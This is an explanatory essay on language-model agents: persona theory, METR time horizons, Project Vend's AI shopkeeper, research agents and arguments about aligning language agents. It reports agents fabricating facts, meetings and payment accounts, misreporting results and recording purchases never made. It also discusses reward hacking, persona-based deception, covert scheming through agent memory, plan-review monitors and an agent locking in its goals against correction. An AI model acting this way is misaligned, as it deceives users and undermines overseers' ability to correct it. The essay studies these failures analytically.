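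In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner attributed people's unease to the minds they perceive in machines rather than to how the machines look. They distinguished agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. In one experiment, people watched a video of a robot filmed either from the front, showing its human-like face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face were more uneasy, and their unease was associated with thinking that the robot could feel, not with thinking that it could plan.

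In another experiment, which used no face, Gray and Wegner described a powerful computer to about 45 people. Those who read that it could feel emotions found it more unnerving than those who read that it could plan and act by itself, or that it was simply powerful. In a third experiment, people were also unnerved by a man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear. People seem to be disturbed when something unexpectedly has or lacks the ability to feel.

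This fits language model agents quite well. A program that plans a delivery route disturbs few people, even though planning is what would make an agent powerful. Megan's excuses are more disturbing because they look like embarrassment. But the evidence is thin, since the computer experiment was small and measured reactions to a written description, not to a system people had worked with.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, and people who used it more often attributed more experience to it. If Gray and Wegner are right, regular users should find these systems more unsettling than other people do, unless familiarity reduces the unease, but the survey didn't measure unease.

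Ratliff's reactions suggest that eeriness is only part of what unsettles people. He describes his anger and loneliness most vividly. An agent would phone to report that it had finished user testing and that the app had 200 users, but it had made all of this up. He hadn't shouted at an adult for years, but he shouted at the agents several times in six months. People tend to trust an agent with a colleague's voice and job title as they would a colleague, so its false reports feel like lies rather than mistakes. One man's account of his own show can't establish how common these reactions are.

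### How deep the likeness goes

Some people think the agents' human manner is a mask. They often illustrate this with a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling face. They think the network has its own goals, which may be nothing like a person's, and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. Marks and colleagues contrast this with what they call the operating system view. In that view, only the character wants or plans anything, and the network runs the character as a computer runs a program.

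They also describe a possibility in between, in which the network learns when to switch characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It can already play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives its users, and checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

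People who think the similarity is real get their best evidence from interpretability research, which studies the processing inside networks. Researchers can find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a trait such as secrecy or sarcasm when a model reads about people. If they add that pattern while the Assistant is replying, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic. In the version of GPT-4o that turned malicious after narrow training, the pattern that most strongly controls the malice also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

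The Assistant itself seems to come from what the model learned before it was trained as an assistant. Researchers found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before that training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional people. Anthropic reports that when researchers pushed two open models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, away from the Assistant along this direction, the models gave themselves new names and careers. When pushed further, they sometimes wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt was.

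These experiments make it hard to argue that the human character is superficial, because changing it inside the network changes what the model does. But they show only that a model represents characters with concepts learned from human writing, not that it thinks as people do. The rest of the processing can be very unfamiliar, as Claude's addition shows. Marks and colleagues also warn that patterns learned from human text may be the easiest for researchers to recognise, which would bias the evidence towards them.

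Another of their experiments fits either view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's sentence "it came up". When heads meant the preferred task, the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. The version without assistant training gave the two nearly equal probabilities in most variants. The model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so a preference was affecting text outside the Assistant character. That preference could belong to the network itself, or the Assistant's traits could be influencing everything the network writes.

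The models' mistakes are also mixed evidence of how humanlike they are. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) found that models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. The mechanism may differ, though, because the models' training text is full of people making this error. Other mistakes don't resemble human ones. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, but replied that it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion.

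Marks and colleagues compare such failures to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may not know the right temperature but is still trying to portray a person. This explanation is plausible for miscounted letters, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can attribute almost any inhuman behaviour to poor writing of a human character. The theory is more convincing when it predicts results in advance. The finding that training a model on insecure code is harmless when the user requested such code is the kind of result it would predict.

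Most of this evidence comes from chatbots and may not carry over to agents that spend much of their training on long tasks. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go without copying human games. Marks and colleagues expect that more reinforcement learning will leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character. Their impression is that the persona account has not become less useful since 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially. Nobody has yet tested the account by using the Assistant's character to predict what each new agent will do on long tasks and counting how often the predictions fail.

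## Why capable agents still make elementary mistakes

Even an agent that can do expert work may fail a long job because of one simple mistake. Such mistakes probably held back the agents of 2023, and the chance of making one grows quickly with the length of the job. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, while one that is 99.9 per cent reliable has about a 90 per cent chance.

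The same relation gives the longest job that an agent will complete at a chosen success rate, s:

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent could now handle tasks ten times as long.

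The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents break both assumptions. If an agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, 99 per cent reliability per step is as good as 99.9 per cent without repairs. But one mistake can lead to others, as when an agent misreads the goal and then works carefully towards the wrong one. Some jobs also include a step that the agent can't do, however often it tries.

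### How long a task an agent can complete

METR measures the combined effect of all this with its time horizon. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long they take when they succeed. Agents then make six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, METR fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

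t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people METR times start with no background, like a new hire, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

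| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), and the last one comes from The Decoder's "METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos" (May 2026). METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May and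 warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but said they were not robust. The series therefore shows very fast growth up to early 2026, but not what happened afterwards.

An agent with a long time horizon can still fail at short tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks, success depends less on luck than on whether the task includes something the agent can't do.

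### Toby Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler account. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls by half each time the task gets longer by h, as the amount of a radioactive substance does over each half-life:

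P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 80 per cent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit Ord's model. Its 50 per cent horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, which under Ord's model implies an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's model predicts a failure rate of about 6 per cent, and the measured rate was 20 per cent. Opus 4.5 was therefore much less dependable on short tasks than its 50 per cent horizon suggested. The 27-minute figure, which still allows one failure in five, is more useful to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

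Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(λt)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 per cent horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to about 44, which removes most of the gap between the prediction and the measured 27 minutes. Matching the measurement would need a k of about 0.48, closer to the human value of 0.37. Ord had expected Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human value, but it was similar to those for other agents. He is puzzled by this, and notes that the data for any single model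 are noisy.

An agent's failure rate can fall as it works even if it doesn't become more careful. If an agent always fails some tasks and does well on the rest, regardless of length, its average success rate drops quickly at first and slowly afterwards. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest this is at least part of the explanation.

Nobody knows the length of the tasks that agents can complete 99 per cent of the time, a success rate Ord considers the standard for much useful work. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model gives about 4 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

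### A shop run by an agent

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Running a shop is much messier. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people restocked the fridge.

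Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15 per six-pack, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. After an employee questioned its 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

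The agent's claim to be wearing a blue blazer was part of a longer episode. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself. When staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, but the agent went back to normal after giving staff this explanation. Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or why it ended.

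The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools, and by the end the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, and it could always see what it had paid for each item.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, another agent built on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also agreed to fix the price of onions months in advance, until an employee mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Two copies of a model tend to miss the same things, so one is poorly suited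 to supervising the other.

Reporters did far more damage than Anthropic's staff did. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested the shopkeeper in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its whole inventory and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the model to be helpful, which leads it to treat customers as a friend would.

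By June 2026, Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than its AI agent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in that claim, and the same article describes a less flattering trial. About 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to another Andon agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo lost several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time.

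Andon's largest trial is a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand and hired two people, then forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It also wrote an attendance policy and forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended firing them only after Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) adds that by August the shop had still made no profit. The forgotten policy is stronger evidence against Luna than the lack of profit, because any competent manager would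 have remembered the policy, while rent alone comes to $90,000 a year and Andon's founders never expected the shop to be lucrative.

### Where the mistakes come from

Early agents often repeated a step that had already failed, or wandered off to a different task. Herd compares this to damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. People with such damage may speak fluently and know a great deal, yet persist with an approach that has stopped working or turn to whatever catches their attention. The comparison describes the agents' behaviour well but doesn't explain it. They probably behave this way because a model continues the text in its prompt, and a record full of similar steps makes another one more likely. The agents Claudius and Cash sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales into slogans about "eternal transcendence", probably because each ecstatic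 message made an ecstatic reply more likely. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer prompts.

An agent's early mistakes can lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with a task that needed no planning, in which a model looked up a number for each word it received and kept a running total. Accuracy on each step fell as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes, so length alone did not explain the decline. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected, which helps to explain why agents improved so much once developers trained them to reason. The experiment used simple arithmetic, so the size of the effect in an ordinary job is unknown.

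The model doesn't distinguish between a planted error and an invented fact. When Claudius needed an account for payments, its model could produce a plausible fake as easily as a real one, and the loop had no step to check whether the account was real. Once saved, an invented fact can shape every later conversation, as Kyle Law's Stanford degree did. This could be how a made-up conversation with Sarah led to Claudius's claims about a signed contract and a blue blazer, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed that.

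Agents also lose information they once had. For example, a rule from the first day can disappear when the scaffold shortens a long record. Luna's policy was still in storage, but nothing prompted a search for it. The lack of lasting memory is partly to blame, but the agent also has to recognise when a rule might apply.

### Research that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, tested agents on work that needs far more expertise than running a shop. The study took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how far developers can control a language model's personas, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000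 for calls to the model, rented processors and access to the web. The papers weren't public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

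The reviewers liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small samples, often hand-picked or artificial, and dropped them when the results were poor. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried a few detectors that failed and then argued that no such detector could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

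The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, although they had the money and time to do so. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was in their instructions.

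The scaffold may have caused some of this. The bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its record each time. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and found most of the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

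The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare, so they may have been harsher than usual. The agents also had to produce a paper and had no way to report failure. Two questions are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, the agents' own referees also rejected the papers. A similar set-up with an older model, Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app, which suggests that the agents struggled because of the kind of work.

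### Judging one's own thinking

The research agents had accurate criticism but used it poorly. Using it well is part of metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Psychologists test part of this ability by asking people to rate their confidence. People with good sensitivity are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and those with good calibration are right about 90 per cent of the time when they are 90 per cent confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that people and language models both have modest sensitivity and are overconfident.

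Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (February 2026) argues that weak metacognition explains much of the difference between language models and competent people. In its example of adding three and negative five, recalling the answer is an ordinary skill. Thinking "better double-check that logic before answering" is metacognition, and doing so reliably at the right moments is a metacognitive skill. People practise these habits until they stop noticing them, so they rarely write them down. A model trained on text gets many examples of grammar, fewer of reasoning, and very few of how people manage their reasoning.

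Herd's main evidence is a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more of their time on strategy. Models often rechecked claims, and on loosely defined problems they tried fewer approaches when they should have tried more. This was the only direct comparison Herd found. It relied largely on open models that are now old, and neither a recording nor a model's written reasoning captures everything that produced the answer.

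Other studies suggest that models have information about their own errors but don't use it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a reasoning model's internal activity, and it could often predict whether the model's answer was correct. On AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable questions, some reasoning models gave confident answers even when their written reasoning included doubts. Reasoning models were often worse at declining to answer than models without reasoning training.

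Herd therefore expects quick gains from training. Developers could train models to write useful criticism of their own work, which raised scores on hard mathematics in one study. They could also have a separate process decide when the model should stop and think again. Telling a model how to think is less promising. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that worked best on a problem, the prompts hurt performance almost as often as they helped.

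Kirgis and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument. The referee copies found the important flaws but listed them alongside dozens of trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Better detection wouldn't have saved those papers, because the agents also needed to recognise which objection was fatal and act on it. Training agents to do that requires a grader that can tell good research from bad. An AI referee could be that grader if its verdicts are accurate, but both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the referees would have recognised a good one.

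Herd thinks better metacognition would also help with safety, since an agent that stops to reconsider could avoid actions it would reject on reflection. He worries that researchers will otherwise trust plausible but mistaken AI advice about alignment. He isn't recommending work on metacognition, though, because it would also speed up AI development.

### Which faults have shrunk and which remain

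Mechanical failures have declined the most. Before the research experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past every obstacle except the bug in their own scaffold. Hamilton's analysis supports this more broadly, because newer models fail less often on tasks of every length.

Agents still invent facts, but checks now catch many of them. During the research runs, helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, found the problem each time. Developers can add such a check wherever there is something to check against, such as a bank balance or a file of results. It is much harder to check whether a research question is worth pursuing.

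Losing track of instructions remains a serious fault, as Luna's policy and the page limit show. Agents' judgement about when to abandon an approach has improved least. More reasoning improved the research papers' writing and use of the literature, but Kirgis and colleagues saw the same basic failures with it as in trial runs without it. Hamilton's k has also barely changed over the years, so agents' success still falls off faster than people's as tasks get longer.

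People share several of these faults. They are overconfident, forget their own rules and stay with a first idea for too long. Inventing a meeting to explain one's own confusion is rarer, but it resembles confabulation, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage fill gaps in memory with false events and believe them. Other faults have no good human parallel. A researcher whose paper had just been rejected would be unlikely to stop work with hours left and half the budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learned about time from people and underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

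The models used in these trials, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the strongest. GPT-6 Astra came later, and Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research. They plan further experiments with Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a larger set of papers.

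## Whether goals written in plain language make agents easier to align

Claudius lost money mainly through poor judgement, and the damage was small. A competent agent that pursued the wrong goal could do far more harm. The main safety argument for language model agents is that they are less likely to pursue the wrong goal when the goal is a sentence anyone can read.

Two philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, made the fullest case for this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They consider only the risk that people lose control of an AGI, and leave aside people who misuse one on purpose. Their argument has five premises:

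1. The chance of losing control of an AGI depends on how hard it is to align one.
2. Misspecified reward, goals that generalise wrongly, and uninterpretability make ordinary trained systems hard to align.
3. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and its software makes it act on them.
4. These sentences remove or greatly reduce all three problems.
5. If AGI is possible at all, language agents can reach it, and developers are likely to build them.

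They conclude that the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the risk by about a factor of ten. Their main example of such an agent is a resident of Park's simulated town.

### The three problems

A reward is misspecified when the formula that scores a system doesn't capture what its designers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. In a boat-racing game, another system circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because its score came from hitting targets, not finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that nobody has to write such a formula for a language agent. The user types "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model such as GPT-4 already interprets this as a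 request to stack the bricks, not flip them over.

Even with the right reward, a system can learn the wrong goal, because training rewards everything that tends to accompany success. Researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. A system that confuses means with ends in this way might also come to value power, which is a useful means to almost any end. Another system learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Nothing in its training distinguished the colour from the shape, and when it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it tended to choose the gem. A user can tell a language agent which feature matters, and that keys are only for opening chests.

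A system is uninterpretable when people can't work out why it does what it does. A neural network's decisions depend on a vast number of parameters, and a single artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars. But anyone can open a language agent's files and read its goal and plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model that writes the plan is still opaque. They reply that human brains are opaque too, yet people predict one another well using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Maria wants coffee and believes the café on the corner has closed, she will probably walk to another one. A language agent works in a similar way, because its software gives the model a list of desires and beliefs and prompts it for a plan that fits them. The argument requires only that the agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires, not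 that it have a mind. They contrast language agents with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its 37th move in one match looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be pivotal. A system that chooses actions in such an unfamiliar way is hard to predict, and in a conflict it might find strategies that people wouldn't expect.

### The arithmetic behind the tenfold reduction

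Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that someone builds AGI and that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the steps gives the overall risk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make two of the steps "very substantially" less likely and one "moderately" less likely, and they try out two meanings for those words:

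| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGIs meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall risk | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

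If "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, the risk falls 200-fold. If they mean cuts of a half and a quarter, it falls about fivefold. The claimed tenfold reduction lies between the two results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the numbers only as illustrations, because they find it hard to assign precise probabilities.

The calculation probably counts the same advantage twice. It lowers the third step because people can read an agent's plans and shut it down in time. But that step assumes that alignment has already proved hard and that some agents are already seeking power. In that case, the written goals and plans are probably less trustworthy than hoped, so reading them would help less. If the third step stays at 0.40, the reductions shrink to 20-fold and less than threefold.

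The estimate also depends heavily on what developers build. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AGI has some other design, and that such a design carries Carlsmith's original 10 per cent risk. The overall risk is then at least 2 per cent, however safe language agents are, so the risk can't fall more than fivefold. For a tenfold reduction, the chance of another design must be below 10 per cent, and for a 200-fold reduction it must be below 0.5 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they allowed for this uncertainty, and argue that governments, companies and consumers will all prefer systems they can understand. But they had in mind agents whose software organises the planning, and leading developers have since moved much of the planning into the model's weights.

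### Herd's separate check on plans

Herd reached a similar conclusion in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), but he relied on several imperfect safeguards together. He would write ethical goals into the agent's instructions alongside the practical ones. His example tells an agent to make its user a lot of money, to make the world a better place, and to check with the user before doing anything that is dangerous, costs more than a set amount, or might put the agent beyond the user's control. He offered this wording only as an illustration. He considered corrigibility the most important goal, which means that an agent lets people correct or stop it.

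His main proposal is a check on each plan before the agent acts. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs, and the agent plans to delete old backups. The scaffold sends the plan to a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the discussion behind it, and prompts the copy to describe how the plan might fail and what its worst side effect could be. The copy's response is that the company might lose its only record of past orders. The scaffold then prompts further copies to estimate how likely that is and averages their estimates. If the harm is too likely or too severe, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person.

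Herd compares the whole system to a committee that brings in a new member for every question. For a harmful plan to succeed, the copy that wrote it would have to outsmart the others. He also recommends using different kinds of models, which makes collusion harder.

The check has a low alignment tax, meaning that it requires few extra resources and barely reduces performance. Developers already have a reason to check whether a plan will work, and they can use the same prompt to check whether it is safe. Herd's later *System 2 Alignment* describes such techniques as taking almost no development effort. It also suggests that the same kind of review could stop an agent's interpretation of its goals from changing dangerously.

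The quality of a review depends on the model that does it, though. Claudius's manager was too lenient, and the agents that wrote research papers didn't act on sound criticism. Herd expected blind spots like these, and he expected developers to weaken any reviewer that used too many resources or rejected too many plans. He concluded that internal review alone couldn't make an agent safe to run unsupervised, but that the full set of safeguards was the best practical plan available.

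He has also suggested making instruction-following the main target of alignment. An agent whose highest goal is to do what its users currently ask will stop when they tell it to, so they can correct a badly worded instruction. An agent with its own fixed idea of human welfare might resist the correction. However, whether an agent that follows instructions does good or harm depends on the people who instruct it.

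### Whether the written goal is the one the agent pursues

Both proposals depend on the agent acting on the sentence in its instructions. The sentence takes effect only through the plan a model produces after reading it, and dispositions from the model's training can also affect that plan. Claudius's trained helpfulness, for example, often interfered with its instructions to make a profit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an extreme version of this problem. They imagine that a future model, GPT-10, has developed goals of its own and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly advances those goals. They think this is unlikely, because the model has no information about the agent it is part of or about whether its answers control anyone's actions. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term scheme it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory,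 where people could read them. As extra protection, they suggest having an older model such as GPT-4 rate how dangerous each plan is, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

Readers challenged this reply when the essay appeared online. One pointed out that companies already train models on fairly long tasks, which in effect teaches a model that it is the core of an agent. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine being a model that answers hundreds of thousands of people a day and forgets each exchange. To manipulate an agent, the model would have to work out that a particular prompt came from one, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but nobody else would notice.

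Another reader thought a capable model would easily recognise that it was running an agent. If a prompt lists the ideas the model would try first, with notes on why each one failed, it almost certainly comes from an agent that has been working on the problem. The model might not need to store a secret plan either, since a similar prompt could lead it to the same plan every time. The reader was right about the first point, because a modern agent's prompt includes a list of tools and the results of its earlier actions. This doesn't show that the model has a secret plan, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can no longer assume that it doesn't know it is running an agent.

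Stored sentences also may not mean what they appear to mean. A reader imagined a version of BabyAGI that saves the opposite of each task and reverses it before use, so that a saved "Do not write a poem" would lead to a poem. The authors replied that anyone who examines the software can work out the translation. This is a good answer for a program that a person wrote, but there is no such code to examine when the process that turns a goal into actions is in the model's weights.

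A more practical difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward a trick that fools the grader as much as it rewards an honest repair. A model trained this way may respond to "Fix this program" by doing whatever looks successful to a grader. The developer still wrote a reward formula, even though the user didn't, and it can be wrong in the same way as the one for the Lego brick.

When a reader raised this kind of training, Kirk-Giannini replied that it would produce something different from a language agent. He and Goldstein claimed only that some ways of building an agent are safer, not that every agent containing a language model is safe. That position is consistent, but it means their argument doesn't cover most of the leading agents of 2026. In their paper, they had already warned that language agents might do badly at tasks that need know-how or experiment, and that companies would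 then invest in reinforcement learning. They proposed limiting such training to separate modules for narrow skills.

Finally, goals written in plain language need interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that is operating a deep-sea vehicle, out of contact with people, and has been told to extract minerals. It discovers an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms, a situation its instructions don't cover. They accept that the agent might dangerously carry on, but reply that a human operator might too, and that the agent would at least leave readable reasons. The comparison with one person is fair, but if a company runs thousands of copies of the same agent, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand human operators would probably disagree with one another.

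### An agent that asks what its own goals are

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a model's common sense to determine what a goal means. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd worries that a model that reasons well enough might reconsider what its goals mean.

He imagines a future agent called SuperClaude that can handle long projects, remembers a little between them, and is as kind and honest as its developers hoped. It has no hidden goal. It has learned to check what each part of a job is for, so it wastes little effort. While reviewing a product, it sorts customer comments into real and fake ones, then asks why it is sorting them. It is doing so to judge the product, and it is judging the product because a user asked. Most of the time it stops there and delivers the result, but the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users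 ask.

Training gives no clear answer because it has rewarded SuperClaude for being helpful, harmless and honest, for finishing whatever task it receives, and for reasoning well, without stating how these fit together. The agent might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or that harmlessness outranks everything else and requires forcing people to be safe. To settle the matter, it might consider what its goals would imply if it ran the world. Its training included nothing like that situation, so its answer would depend on how the training generalises. The key-collecting system went wrong when researchers moved it to a different world, whereas SuperClaude could reach an unfamiliar situation just by thinking about one.

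Once the agent had settled on an interpretation of its goals, it would have a reason to protect it, since a later change could defeat its current aims. In one of Herd's test sessions, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, without being asked. Herd once hoped that agents would lock in their original, well-meant goals this way. He now thinks it more likely that an agent would first examine which goals are really the most important, and then lock in the result.

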